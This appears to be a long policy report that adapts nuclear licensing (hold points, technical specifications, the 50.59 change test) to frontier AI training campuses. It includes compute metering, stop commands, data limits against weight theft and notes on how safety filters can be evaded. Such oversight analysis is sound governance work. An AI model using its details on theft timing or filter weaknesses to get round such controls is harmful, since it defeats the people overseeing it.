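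The actual loss should be smaller, because a compute operator can switch the accelerators to other work during a hold, just as a reactor can keep selling electricity. If that work paid half the normal price, a one-week hold would cost $126 million.

The developer could save more by continuing to train while testers examined the saved copy. After the hold at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the run has about 16 days left, so a week of testing would cause no delay. But when the results arrived, the run would have reached 6 × 10²⁶ operations, and the campus would contain a more capable, untested model. This is a reasonable risk only if the protections against theft have already passed their tests and no one is using the model.

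#### Who decides whether the run continues

At the first two hold points, the developer could approve its own results and notify the regulator, as Southern Nuclear did. The regulator itself would need to approve the third, because that decision depends on a forecast and the developer has a strong commercial reason to be optimistic.

The NRC can let companies approve their own results partly because its inspectors work at the site. Vogtle's license required Southern Nuclear to report any violation of the start-up conditions within 24 hours. In that time, the example campus could perform 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than four times the amount at the first hold point. The cloud company's software should therefore pause the run automatically at each hold point and resume it only after the responsible person signs off.

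## Writing operating limits: reactor technical specifications as a template

Once a reactor is running, the NRC relies on technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the license, rather than approving each day's operation. Its inspectors check that the company obeys these limits. A compute facility would need something similar, because start-up approvals cover only the first large run and the state of the halls at that time.

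The rule on technical specifications, 10 CFR 50.36, dates from December 1968, and the current version is in eCFR's *Technical specifications*. The NRC's summary of its July 2026 proposal lists no change to the rule. The agency proposed more changes in September, and the list of them in Hale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026) includes event reporting but not operating limits. Part 53, which became final in March, has its own rule on technical specifications for companies that choose to be licensed under it.

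### What the specifications contain

A company proposes technical specifications when it applies to operate a reactor, and takes the numbers from its safety analysis report. If the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC sets that as the limit. The company also writes down the reason for each limit, but the reasons are not binding.

*Safety limits* protect the physical barriers around the radioactive material. The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), a model text for reactors designed by Westinghouse, caps the pressure in the cooling system at 2,735 psi. If a running reactor exceeds this limit, the operators have one hour to bring the pressure down and stop the chain reaction. The company may not restart the reactor until the NRC agrees.

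*Limiting safety system settings* are the points at which automatic devices act, and they must be far enough from a safety limit to keep the plant from reaching it. A typical Westinghouse reactor runs at about 2,235 psi and shuts itself down at about 2,385 psi, which is 350 psi below the safety limit.

*Limiting conditions for operation* set the minimum equipment or performance the plant must have, and *surveillance requirements* are the tests, calibrations and inspections that show whether the plant meets those conditions.

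*Design features* are materials and layouts that would significantly affect safety if altered. *Administrative controls* cover the company's organization, procedures, records and reports. For instance, the standard text lets a shift run below its minimum crew for up to two hours when someone is unexpectedly absent.

Part 53 keeps most of this structure. It adds a limit on how much radioactive material the reactor may contain and requires limiting conditions only for safety-related equipment, according to eCFR's *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*.

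### Which items get a limiting condition

Under 50.36, a limiting condition is mandatory for anything that meets at least one of four criteria:

1. It is an instrument that detects a significant weakening of the pipes and vessel that hold the cooling water, and shows this in the control room.
2. It is a value, design feature or restriction that the accident analysis takes as its starting point.
3. It is equipment that the plant mainly relies on to control an accident.
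4. Operating experience or a probabilistic risk assessment has shown that it matters significantly to public safety.

The second and third criteria apply to accidents that threaten one of the barriers around the fission products.

The NRC set out these criteria in a July 1993 policy statement and added them to the rule two years later. Earlier specifications had grown very long because nobody had a firm test for what to leave out. The reform let companies move less important items into documents they control. One plant's owner, for example, wanted to remove its limits on a high-voltage transmission line, arguing that the plant needed the line to keep generating electricity but not for safety. Licenses issued before August 18, 1995, did not have to change, though the NRC encourages their holders to adopt the newer format.

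A compute regulator should start with criteria like these. Even a limit on a minor item can shut down a site, and a long list of limits makes it harder for staff on duty to know which alarms matter.

### One entry: a diesel generator out of service

Entry 3.8.1 of the standard text requires the plant to have two working connections to the grid and two working emergency diesel generators while the reactor is running, and after shutdown until it has cooled below about 200°F. The table shows what the operators must do if one generator fails.

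| Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|
| Check that the grid connections work | 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| Find any equipment that relies on the failed generator and whose backup is also out of service, and treat both as unavailable | 4 hours after discovering the combination |
| Show that the other generator does not have the same fault, or start it as a test | 24 hours |
| Repair the failed generator | 72 hours |
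| If any of these deadlines passes: stop the chain reaction | 6 more hours |
| If any of these deadlines passes: partly cool the reactor | 12 more hours |

One generator is enough to run the emergency equipment after an accident, and the second is a spare in case the first fails. The NRC designed the standard limits to preserve that spare, and the 72 hours are a temporary exception. The 24-hour check addresses problems that could disable both generators, such as bad fuel, which worry risk analysts.

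The deadlines get shorter as the plant loses more protection. If a grid connection is also out, the operators have 12 hours to restore either it or the generator. If both generators are out, they have two hours to repair one. The deadlines can differ between plants. The NRC gave one plant seven days to repair a generator and temporarily extended this to 14 days while workers cleaned and coated a fuel tank.

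The surveillance requirements in the same entry specify how staff must test the generators. Every 31 days, staff start each generator, check its voltage and frequency, and run it near full load for at least an hour. Every 184 days, they check that it reaches the right voltage and frequency within about ten seconds of starting. Every 18 months, they run it for 24 hours.

The company may extend most of these intervals by a quarter, so a 31-day test is late only after 38.75 days. If staff discover they have missed a test, they usually have at least another 24 hours to do it, provided they expect the equipment to pass. Since March 2009, companies have also been able to move the intervals into a program they control (NRC 2015). The license still requires the test, but the company can then change its timing without a license amendment.

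### The default shutdown rule

No list of conditions can cover every combination of failures. Limiting condition for operation (LCO) 3.0.3 applies when operators have missed a deadline and the entry contains no further instruction, or when the entry does not cover the situation. It also applies where an entry specifically calls for it, for example when three or more of the four power sources in entry 3.8.1 have failed.

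The operators must begin preparing to shut down within one hour. They must stop the chain reaction within seven hours of the start, cool the reactor to below about 350°F within 13 hours, and cool it to below about 200°F within 37. If they fix the problem during this time, they can stop the shutdown.

These deadlines give the crew time to shut the reactor down in an orderly way without straining the plant, although the chain reaction itself can stop in seconds. Based on operating experience, NRC (2001) allows 6 hours for the first stage of an ordinary shutdown from full power and 36 for the last. LCO 3.0.3 adds an hour to each.

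A compute facility could stop faster than a reactor, but it also benefits from an orderly procedure. If the operator cuts power to a training run, the developer loses all the work since the last saved copy of the model. For any failure the drafters had not thought of, a default rule for the example campus might forbid new frontier jobs immediately and give the operator one hour to save and pause existing ones.

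### More time, and permission to break a limit

A fixed 72-hour deadline stays the same whatever the condition of the rest of the plant. The NRC therefore lets some companies calculate a *risk-informed completion time* from a probabilistic risk assessment. The industry's method, which the NRC has accepted, generally lets an outage continue until it has added one in 100,000 to the probability of core damage, up to 30 days. If losing a generator raised the core damage frequency by 1 in 10,000 per year, the allowance would be a tenth of a year, or 36.5 days, so the 30-day cap would apply. If a pump then failed and the increase rose to 5 in 10,000 per year, the allowance for that combination would be only 7.3 days. After an unexpected failure, the company has to recalculate within 12 hours or the original deadline, whichever is shorter.

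Compute operators lack the accident frequencies this calculation needs, but they can calculate how much data a thief could copy, or how many operations a hall could perform, before a repair is finished. The draft limits below use those quantities to set deadlines.

The NRC can also temporarily choose not to enforce a limit. A company may ask for this *enforcement discretion* when, say, a repair needs a few more hours and a forced shutdown would bring no safety benefit. The company has to explain why the delay is safe, and the NRC can still penalize any violation that caused the problem. EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a set of slides critical of the NRC, criticizes the agency for tolerating other violations without formal analysis but describes this procedure as an exception. A compute regulator should have a similarly formal procedure, because developers will ask for extra time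 when a valuable run is nearly finished, and a written record would show whether the regulator gives every company the same answer.

In an emergency, 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets operators take reasonable action that breaks a license condition or technical specification without first asking the NRC. They may do so only if the public needs protection immediately and they can see no adequate way to provide it within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand, and the company must tell the NRC within an hour. The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) includes this clause in every power reactor's operating license. In a combined license, the clause applies only after the NRC has found that the finished plant meets its criteria.

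The example campus might need such a clause during a cyberattack. If an intruder were moving through the monitoring network, the cloud company might have to disconnect the network and break its own metering limit. The clause should cover threats to the public but not a developer's deadline or the cost of idle chips.

### Draft limits for the example campus

The first draft limit, on metering, requires each hall doing frontier work to have two independent measures of computing use, an electricity meter and the accelerators' own activity counters. Its conditions follow the pattern of the generator entry.

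| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One measure fails in a hall | Compare the other with the list of scheduled jobs | 1 hour, then every 8 hours |
| | Check other halls for the same fault | 24 hours |
| | Repair the failed measure | 72 hours |
| Both measures fail in a hall | Restore one | 4 hours |
| Any deadline passes | Save and pause frontier jobs in the hall | 1 more hour |

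As surveillance, the operator would run a job of known size every seven days and confirm that the two readings agree within 5 percent.

The four-hour deadline is based on the hall's speed. At 6.25 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, a hall performs about 9 × 10²³ operations in four hours, or 0.9 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations. If a hall had no working way to measure its operations for 18.5 days, its user could complete such a run without a reliable count of them.

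The next table lists all six draft limits. It uses the earlier assumption that an accelerator rents for $3 an hour, so an idle hall costs $187,500 an hour and an idle campus $1.5 million.

| Limit | What measures it | What happens when it fails | Example of a false alarm's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working measures of computing use in each hall | Electricity meters and accelerator counters | Repair, then a pause, as in the table above | $375,000 for pausing one hall for two hours |
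| No more than 10 megabits per second of outgoing data from a training hall | Equipment on each outside connection | An automatic switch cuts the connection within one minute, and staff restore it after finding the cause | Little, because training can continue inside the hall |
| Two separate ways to stop any job within five minutes | A monthly test on a harmless job | One fails: repair within 24 hours. Both fail: cut power to the affected hall within one hour | About $280,000 for an idle hour and half an hour of lost work |
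| No run above 10²⁶ operations without notice to the regulator | A running total for each model, including earlier training | Software pauses the run at 9.5 × 10²⁵. Above 10²⁶, it may resume only with the regulator's permission | $6 million for pausing the whole campus for four hours |
| Two qualified monitors on duty | A signed shift log and hourly check-ins | One absent: replace within two hours. Both absent: pause frontier jobs within 15 minutes | $750,000 for pausing the whole campus for half an hour |
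| No more than 100 running copies of a model that has not passed its safety tests | The software that assigns jobs to accelerators | Stop the extra copies immediately | Up to $2,400 an hour, at eight accelerators per copy |

Like a reactor's safety limit, the limit on unannounced runs has an automatic trigger set below it, which pauses the run at 9.5 × 10²⁵. At full speed, the campus would take another 2.8 hours to reach the limit, so a slow response by the software would not immediately cause a violation. The limit on copies is adapted from Part 53's restriction on the amount of radioactive material in a reactor.

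The one-minute deadline for outgoing data depends on the speed of the connection. If the limiter failed on a link of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy 75 gigabytes in a minute, less than 4 percent of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. A 72-hour repair time like the generator's would be too long, because the thief could copy the whole model in 27 minutes.

This limit would not work in a hall that serves customers. If each copy of a model uses eight accelerators and sends 100 kilobits of text per second to all its users combined, a hall full of copies would send about 780 megabits per second of legitimate traffic. A thief who could use that much capacity could take the weights in about 5.7 hours. The operator would have to limit each connection separately and check that it carries only answers to users, which is harder than measuring the total. Keeping unreleased models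 out of these halls would be safer.

The 1995 criteria help explain why these items belong on the list. Meters detect a loss of control over computing use, much as leak detectors do for cooling water. The theft analysis is based partly on the speed of outside connections, and the operator relies on the stop command to end a dangerous job. The regulator could add other items based on lessons from incidents. Cooling pumps would usually meet none of the four criteria, because the computers stop when the pumps do. Backup generators would also be left off the list unless the monitoring equipment depended on them.

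Companies could afford some false alarms. If false alarms paused every hall for two hours each month, the campus would lose $36 million a year, less than 0.3 percent of the $13 billion its accelerators would earn at full use. But frequent false alarms would teach the monitors to ignore real ones, so the regulator should require the operator to report how often false alarms happen.

### Where the template works and where it does not

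These limits mostly concern equipment and staff. An inspector can check whether a switch cuts a connection or whether two people are on duty, and both the operator and the regulator will get the same answer.

Model behavior is much harder to limit in this way. Engineers know roughly how far a reactor's pressure limit is from danger, because they have calculated the strength of the steel, and builders test the system at about 3,100 psi before it operates. Suppose a compute license required a model to refuse 99 percent of dangerous requests in a standard test. No one could say how much safer the model would be at 99.9 percent, or whether 98 percent would lead to a disaster. A new way of phrasing requests might also suddenly lower the real refusal rate without changing the test score.

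Compute has a similar weakness. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, more training compute reduces a model's prediction errors fairly smoothly, but practical abilities can appear in jumps. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, and performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² training operations. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is gradual. The article argues that all-or-nothing measures still often matter in practice. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks would care when a model can first complete one, even if its partial attempts had been improving for months.

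Reactor limits too can miss a growing hazard, even when they are measurable. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The specifications banned any leak through the vessel, but the operators could not tell where the leaking water came from. They monitored the total leakage from unknown sources, which had stayed below its limit of one gallon per minute.

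A compute license can still require the safeguards around a model to be working. If a company uses a filter to block dangerous requests, a limiting condition could require the filter to check every request and give the company a few minutes to restore it after a failure. Staff could test the filter each hour with sample requests. These tests would show whether the filter had stopped working, but they would not detect a new kind of attack that the filter could never recognize.

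Measurements of behavior are more useful for starting an investigation than for triggering an automatic shutdown, which would respond to harmless causes the same way as to an attack. If the filter flagged twice as many requests as in the previous week, the operator might have 24 hours to find out why. The cause could be an attack, a change to the filter, or chemistry students using the model for homework.

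### How a compute threshold ages

A pressure limit can last for the life of a reactor because new research does not make its steel easier to burst. Compute thresholds are not as stable because algorithms improve. The same article cites estimates that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a year from now a developer could match the ability of today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

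The regulator would have to lower the threshold to keep covering models of the same ability. But the article also reports that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, so the regulator would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the largest runs. The table starts both approaches at 10²⁶ and assumes that the past rates continue, with fourfold growth for the largest runs.

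| Years later | Threshold for the same ability | Time to reach it on the example campus | Threshold for the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 2.3 days | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 22 hours | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 hours | 6.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 hours | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

After four years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 10,000. Both rates could change, but the conflict would remain as long as algorithms improve and the largest runs grow.

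The regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. If it wants to find every model that could help with a particular kind of attack, it needs the falling threshold and will soon receive notices from many small companies. The rising threshold concentrates attention on models with new abilities and, as the article points out, lets defenders prepare while only a few developers have those abilities. With the two thresholds suggested earlier, the regulator could let the threshold for full review rise with the largest runs and keep the threshold for a notice much lower.

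The figure should also be easy to update, as some reactor limits are. The standard specifications refer to a separate report for some limits on the core, and the company recalculates those limits for each load of fuel using methods the NRC has approved. A compute license could likewise require the operator to obey "the current threshold" and set the number in a separate document, which the regulator would revise every six months, when the campus re-equips its next hall.

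The operator would have to recalibrate its meters at the same time. A hall re-equipped after four years could do almost four times as much computing on the same electricity, so a meter calibrated for the old chips would miss nearly three quarters of the operations.

#### Agreeing on what to count

Training compute has no standard measure. Most estimates count only the final run of a model's initial training, while the European Union's AI Act also counts later training and the production of artificial training data. If a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for the initial run and as many again for reinforcement learning, the model is 10 percent below a threshold of 10²⁶ by the narrow count and 80 percent above it by the broad one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would instead have treated a modified model as a new one if the extra training exceeded 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

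The broad count suits the example campus better because it is harder to avoid. The license would need to specify which activities count, just as the generator entry specifies the voltage and frequency required for a successful start.

#### Runs that use several sites

Meters on the example campus cannot count operations performed elsewhere, so the cloud company could question customers at a lower threshold. Once a customer had used 10²⁵ operations within 30 days, it would have to declare in writing whether the work was part of a larger run and, if so, give the run's total so far. To hide a run of 10²⁶ operations within that period, a developer would then have to divide it among more than ten operators or make a false declaration.

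Many ordinary customers would also have to file a short declaration. About 3,900 accelerators running for 30 days would reach 10²⁵ operations, and a customer could easily need that many accelerators to serve a finished model. The declaration would be a small burden for a company of that size, but pausing the job while the regulator investigated would be a bigger one, so the job should be allowed to continue after it reaches 10²⁵ operations.

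Runs that use several sites also conflict with the limit on outgoing data. The sites have to exchange partial results, which usually takes far more than 10 megabits per second. The operator would need to approve an encrypted connection to each named site, meter it separately and keep the ordinary limit on all other traffic. The regulator could then compare the approved connections with the developer's declaration to see which other sites' meters to check.

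## Deciding which changes need approval: the 10 CFR 50.59 test

A reactor's technical specifications cover only a small part of the plant. The safety analysis report describes many more pumps, procedures and calculations, and the company changes some of them every month. Under 10 CFR 50.59, it can make a change without NRC approval if a series of tests shows that the change leaves the basis for the license essentially intact. The NRC proposed revising this rule in July 2026, but the proposal is not final and the existing rule remains in force.

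The rule determines only whether the NRC has to review a change before the company makes it. Some changes that need approval would improve the plant's safety, and the company remains responsible for the safety of any change it approves itself.

### How a company tests a change

The company first screens the change, which means checking whether it affects anything the report relies on. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an addition, removal or modification counts as a "change" if it affects a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) gives the example of a pump whose bearings the report doesn't mention. The company must still consider the effect of new bearings, because the report describes what the pump has to do.

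New job titles and equivalent spare parts do not count as changes. The company can also take a pump out of service for maintenance, but the NRC warned that leaving it out for a long time has the same effect as removing it. Where another regulation has its own test for changes, as for emergency plans, the company uses that test instead.

The company then checks the technical specifications. If the change requires altering them, it needs a license amendment, however small the effect on safety. If they can stay as they are, the company applies the eight criteria in 50.59(c)(2). It needs an amendment if the answer to any of these questions is yes:

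1. Would an accident in the report become more than minimally more frequent?
2. Would equipment that is important to safety become more than minimally more likely to malfunction?
3. Would the consequences of an accident in the report become more than minimally worse?
4. Would the consequences of an equipment malfunction become more than minimally worse?
5. Could the change cause a type of accident that the report does not consider?
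6. Could important equipment malfunction with a result that the report does not consider?
7. Would the change exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers around the fission products?
8. Would the company depart from a method of calculation that the report uses to set the design or show that it is safe?

The eighth criterion prevents a company from adopting a more lenient analysis, updating its report, and then using that analysis to show that a riskier modification passes the other tests. The company may still adjust a method without approval if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", or switch to one the NRC has approved for the same use.

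The rule gives no figure for "minimal". For consequences, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, allows a change to take up to 10 percent of the remaining margin. Suppose a report lists a dose of 5 rem to a person at the site boundary after an assumed core melt, and the limit is 25 rem. The margin is 20 rem, so a change may add 2 rem. The new dose of 7 rem is then the starting point, so the next change may add 1.8 rem. Seven changes of the maximum size would take just over half the original margin without any of them needing approval.

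### Records, reports and inspections

The company has to explain in writing why a change does not need an amendment, in a document called a 50.59 evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of the changes with a summary of each evaluation. A company that is applying for a combined license or building under one must do this at least every six months. In September 2026, the NRC made a separate proposal meant to cut routine reporting, according to Hale, but it was not final by late October.

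NRC inspectors later read a sample of the evaluations, but they can miss a lot, as the San Onofre plant in California shows. In 2010 and 2011, Southern California Edison replaced the plant's four steam generators, largely under 50.59. The new generators were meant to do the same job as the old ones, but each had 377 more tubes and a different internal layout. In January 2012, a tube leaked in a generator that had been running for less than a year. Engineers found that tubes had vibrated and worn against each other, and Edison permanently closed both reactors in June 2013.

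In 2014, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the inspectors who examined Edison's evaluation in 2009 had missed weaknesses in it. A full review might also have missed the fault, because the supplier's computer model had underestimated the conditions that caused the vibration. But the case shows why a replacement shouldn't be assumed harmless just because it performs the same function.

### The "unreviewed safety question" and the 1999 rule

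The AEC introduced 50.59 in 1962 and revised its criteria in 1968. Under the older wording, a company needed approval for any change involving an "unreviewed safety question". A change involved one if it might increase the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction, create a new type of either, or reduce the margin of safety behind a technical specification.

Read literally, 10 CFR 50.59 required approval for any change that might increase risk, even slightly. Industry guidance from 1989 let companies disregard increases too small to establish, and the NRC left this conflict unresolved for years.

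The dispute became urgent at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. An engineer, George Galatis, objected that workers at Unit 1 routinely moved the entire core into the storage pool during refueling, although the safety analysis assumed they would normally move about a third. By spring 1996, all three Millstone reactors were shut down. That October, the NRC asked every reactor company to explain how it kept its plant consistent with its design documents.

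The NRC sometimes treated a mismatch between a plant and its report as a "de facto" change that the company had failed to evaluate. When a commenter asked that the new rule cover only proposed changes, the NRC refused. It accepted that a company could not get prior approval for a change that had already happened, but said the company might still need approval before resolving the mismatch by rewriting its report.

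The NRC proposed the new rule in October 1998 and received comments from 60 organizations and individuals, including 35 utilities with power reactors. A few commenters thought NEI's guidance made a new rule unnecessary. The final version appeared in October 1999 and took effect in March 2001, after the NRC had issued guidance on it. The new rule allowed "minimal" increases in risk and replaced the vague test for safety margins with the criteria on barriers and methods. It also dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", because people confused the need for a review with a finding that a change was unsafe.

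### The July 2026 proposal

In 1999 the NRC did not let companies use probabilistic risk assessments in this test. It now proposes to allow them as an option for the first two criteria, on accident frequency and equipment malfunctions. The assessment would have to cover the change fully and use a model the NRC had accepted in an earlier case. The company would also have to preserve the plant's safety margins and multiple layers of protection.

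The numerical limits appear in Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026):

| Measure | Largest increase from one change, per year | Limit on the plant's total, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Large early release | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ |

In the earlier accident sequence, a plant loses grid power and both diesel generators fail. If new generator controls raised the probability of a double failure from 0.2 to 0.25 percent, the core damage frequency would rise by 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year and the frequency of a large early release by 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, both just within the limits. If the probability rose to 0.3 percent instead, the core damage frequency would rise by 9 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which exceeds the limit.

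The limit on the total keeps small increases from adding up indefinitely, but it still allows many of them. A plant with a core damage frequency of 3 × 10⁻⁵ could make about 140 changes of the maximum size before reaching the limit.

The other part of the proposal concerns methods of calculation. Companies now often need an amendment to replace an old computer model with a more accurate one. Under a new section, 50.221, the NRC could instead approve a company's program for checking its models against data and measuring their uncertainty. The company could then change a model under that program without another review. The NRC expects this to be especially useful for new reactor designs, whose developers will collect much of their data after start-up. The advisory committee doubts this, because developers without operating experience may struggle to set up a convincing program.

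The committee supports the proposal overall but sees a gap in the risk option. Companies would have to show that they had kept enough safety margin and layers of protection, but the draft guidance gives little detail on how. NRC staff now check these judgments when they review amendment requests. Under the risk option, companies would make them without that review, so the committee wants early inspections of these "self-approvals".

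The NRC's October 2026 rule on government-demonstrated reactors does not contain these revisions, so companies still have to use the 1999 criteria.

### Digital controls and shared software faults

Regulators wrote the 50.59 test for pumps, valves and analog circuits. Digital controls are harder to evaluate because copies of the same program can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

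Suppose a reactor has four sensor channels and needs any two to trigger a shutdown. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail is about 4 in a billion. But if all four run the same software, and it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a fault that disables them together, that shared fault is 2,500 times as likely as the independent failures. Adding more identical channels would barely help. These probabilities are assumptions, and it is hard to assign any probability to real software faults.

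Common-cause failure matters most for the criterion on malfunctions with a new result. A reactor might have two feedwater pumps, which supply water to the steam generators, each with its own analog controller. If a single digital controller replaces both, one fault could stop both pumps. The company needs approval if its safety analysis report does not already consider the loss of both pumps. If the report does consider it, the result is not new, but the company must still check that losing both pumps has not become much more likely.

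For years, companies and the NRC disagreed about how to make such judgments without reliable failure rates. In May 2018, the NRC clarified its position in a notice called RIS 2002-22 Supplement 1. It lets a company use features of the design, the quality of the development process, and the product's operating history to argue that a software failure is sufficiently unlikely. The failure must be much less likely than the single failures in the safety analysis. The notice was intended for equipment such as relays and chiller controls, not for replacing the main systems that shut down a reactor or start its emergency cooling.

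NEI then wrote Appendix D to its 50.59 guidance, NEI 96-07, to walk engineers through screening and each of the eight criteria for a digital change. The NRC accepted the appendix, with clarifications, when it revised its own guide in June 2020, and it revised that guide again a year later.

Larger upgrades still go to the NRC. Duke Energy's Oconee plant in South Carolina was the first in the country to install a fully digital reactor protection system. Duke withdrew its 2005 application and applied again on January 31, 2008. The NRC approved the upgrade on January 28, 2010. Workers installed it in the first of the plant's three reactors in 2011 and in the last in 2013. To guard against a common-cause failure, Duke provided means of starting emergency cooling that did not depend on the new software.

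That review took two years, half the service life of the accelerators on the example campus. A compute regulator could not take that long over each major software change, but the smaller upgrades offer a useful precedent. For those, the NRC allowed structured evidence about the software in place of a precise failure rate, but only for equipment whose failure the plant could withstand.

### The criteria rewritten for compute

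The compute version below assumes that the cloud company holds the license and that a safety analysis like the one outlined earlier exists. "Protections" means the meters, data limits, stop commands and model safeguards that the analysis relies on.

| Subject of the criterion | Compute version | Could the company answer it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident frequency | Would theft, misuse or an unreported run become noticeably more likely? | Partly: it can count people with access and outside connections, but not predict attacks |
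| Malfunction likelihood | Would a protection become noticeably more likely to fail? | Yes, for equipment with test records |
| Accident consequences | Would an accident do noticeably more harm, for example because a model is more capable? | No, if the model does not exist yet |
| Malfunction consequences | Could more computing or data escape control before staff repaired a failed protection? | Yes |
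| New type of accident | Could the change cause an accident missing from the analysis? | Partly: no one can show that the list is complete |
| New malfunction result | Could one fault disable protections that the analysis treats as separate? | Usually, by tracing which systems share software |
| Barrier limits | Would a barrier exceed its design limit, such as the minimum time needed to copy the weights? | Yes, for limits on data |
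| Methods | Would anyone change how they count operations or test models? | Yes, once the regulator has approved a method |

The developer would have to supply the answers about models.

### Five changes at the example campus

The table applies the three steps to five likely changes, using the draft operating limits from the previous section.

| Change | Touches a function in the analysis? | Alters an operating limit? | Outcome |
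|---|---|---|---|
| Like-for-like chip swap | No, if the built-in software is the same | No | Keep a maintenance record |
| New accelerator generation | Yes | Yes, as drafted | Approval |
| Scheduler update | Usually | Only if it affects the stop commands or job limits | Written evaluation, and approval if protections come to share a fault |
| New training method | Yes | Not necessarily | Approval if the gain is large or unknown |
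| New tenant | Depends on the work | No | Identity check, and approval if the work is outside the analysis |

#### A like-for-like chip swap

If 5 percent of the campus's accelerators fail each year, technicians will replace about 68 a day. An identical chip is equivalent to the one it replaces, so evaluating each replacement would be pointless. But a replacement may arrive with newer firmware, the software built into the chip. The accelerators' activity counters provide one of the two measures of computing use in each hall, and new firmware could change how they count, so technicians should check the firmware version as well as the part number.

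#### A new accelerator generation

The draft limits allow both measures of a hall's computing use to be out of service for four hours, long enough for the hall to complete 0.9 percent of a run of 10²⁶ operations. With chips four years newer, the hall could complete about 3.5 percent of the run in that time, so replacing the chips would increase the consequences of a malfunction by far more than a minimal amount.

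The company could restore the original protection by cutting the repair deadline to about an hour, but it would need approval to change that limit. The regulator could avoid this problem by writing the limit as a number of operations, so that the deadline would shorten automatically as the chips got faster. The company would still have to consider whether the new chips could run more copies of a dangerous model.

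In 1999 the NRC agreed that a reactor company may install and test a modification before getting permission to use it, as long as the installation and tests do not themselves need approval. The company bears the cost if the NRC later refuses. The campus's owner could likewise install new accelerators and test them with harmless jobs while the regulator decides whether they may run frontier workloads.

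#### A scheduler update

An update to the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to accelerators, could affect safety even if it is only meant to save electricity by packing jobs more tightly. The scheduler may also count the running copies of an untested model, pause a run at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations and carry out a stop command. The company would have to check whether the update affects any of these functions, as a reactor company would check how new bearings affect a pump.

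The limits require two separate ways to stop a job. If the update sent both through the scheduler, one programming error could disable both, so the company would need approval. If the second method cut the electricity without using the scheduler, the company could usually approve the update itself. It could base its evaluation on the same three kinds of evidence used for a small digital upgrade at a reactor, and run the update in one hall for a week to gain some operating history before installing it in the others.

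Urgent security fixes should also go through the test, perhaps in a shorter form. The NRC requires an evaluation even for changes that it prompted. For example, a plant might connect an extra diesel generator to comply with a rule on power failures, but the connection could make the existing electrical equipment less reliable.

If the company updates the scheduler every two weeks, a report every 24 months would cover 52 versions, most of them already replaced. A quarterly report would let inspectors examine changes while the software was still in use.

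#### A new training method

A developer might find a way to make a model much better at writing software with the same number of operations. The accelerators, meters and stop commands would be unchanged, so a test that covered only equipment would miss the change. The developer also could not predict how much more harm a thief or a malicious customer could do with the new model.

Developers adjust their methods constantly, and sending every adjustment to the regulator would overwhelm it. Developers could first compare the old and new methods in small trial runs. A trial run of 10²³ operations takes about 27 minutes in one hall. If the new method matched the old one's test scores with less than half the compute, the developer would need approval before using it in a run above the threshold. Algorithms have recently taken about nine months to improve by that much, so a single change that large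 would be unusual. The main weakness of this rule is that an improvement may appear only in a large run, so the hold points during training would still be necessary.

#### A new tenant

Section 50.59 does not cover administrative changes at a reactor, such as new reporting lines. But a new tenant at a compute facility may change the main hazard, because the tenant chooses the workload.

Suppose a drug company rents a quarter of one of the shared halls, about 15,600 accelerators. If it kept them all busy, it would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over a week and would have to declare whether the work was part of a larger run. Whether the work needed approval would also depend on the kind of model. If the safety analysis covered only language models, a model that designs molecules could create a new type of accident, so the regulator would need to approve it. A film studio renting the same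 machines for special effects would need only an identity check and its own network connection.

### Where the test breaks without an agreed baseline

The 50.59 test compares a plant before and after a change. It works because the company and the NRC have already agreed on a description of the plant, a list of accidents and a way to calculate their consequences. Without that agreement, a "more than minimal" increase has no clear meaning. An AI developer could argue that cyberattacks were already on the accident list, so a model with better hacking skills created no new type of accident. The regulator could reply that attacks would now do far more damage, but neither side could point to an agreed figure for how dangerous the old model was.

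The NRC has a milder version of this problem with some newer reactors, whose licenses rest more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment than those of older plants. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* explains that the 50.59 criteria may not readily apply to these reactors. In *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026), the NRC therefore accepts a separate method for evaluating changes at these plants, though companies must request exemptions from the ordinary rules to use it. Because even among reactors the test depends on the kind of baseline analysis, a compute regulator would have to agree on its baseline analysis before writing detailed criteria.

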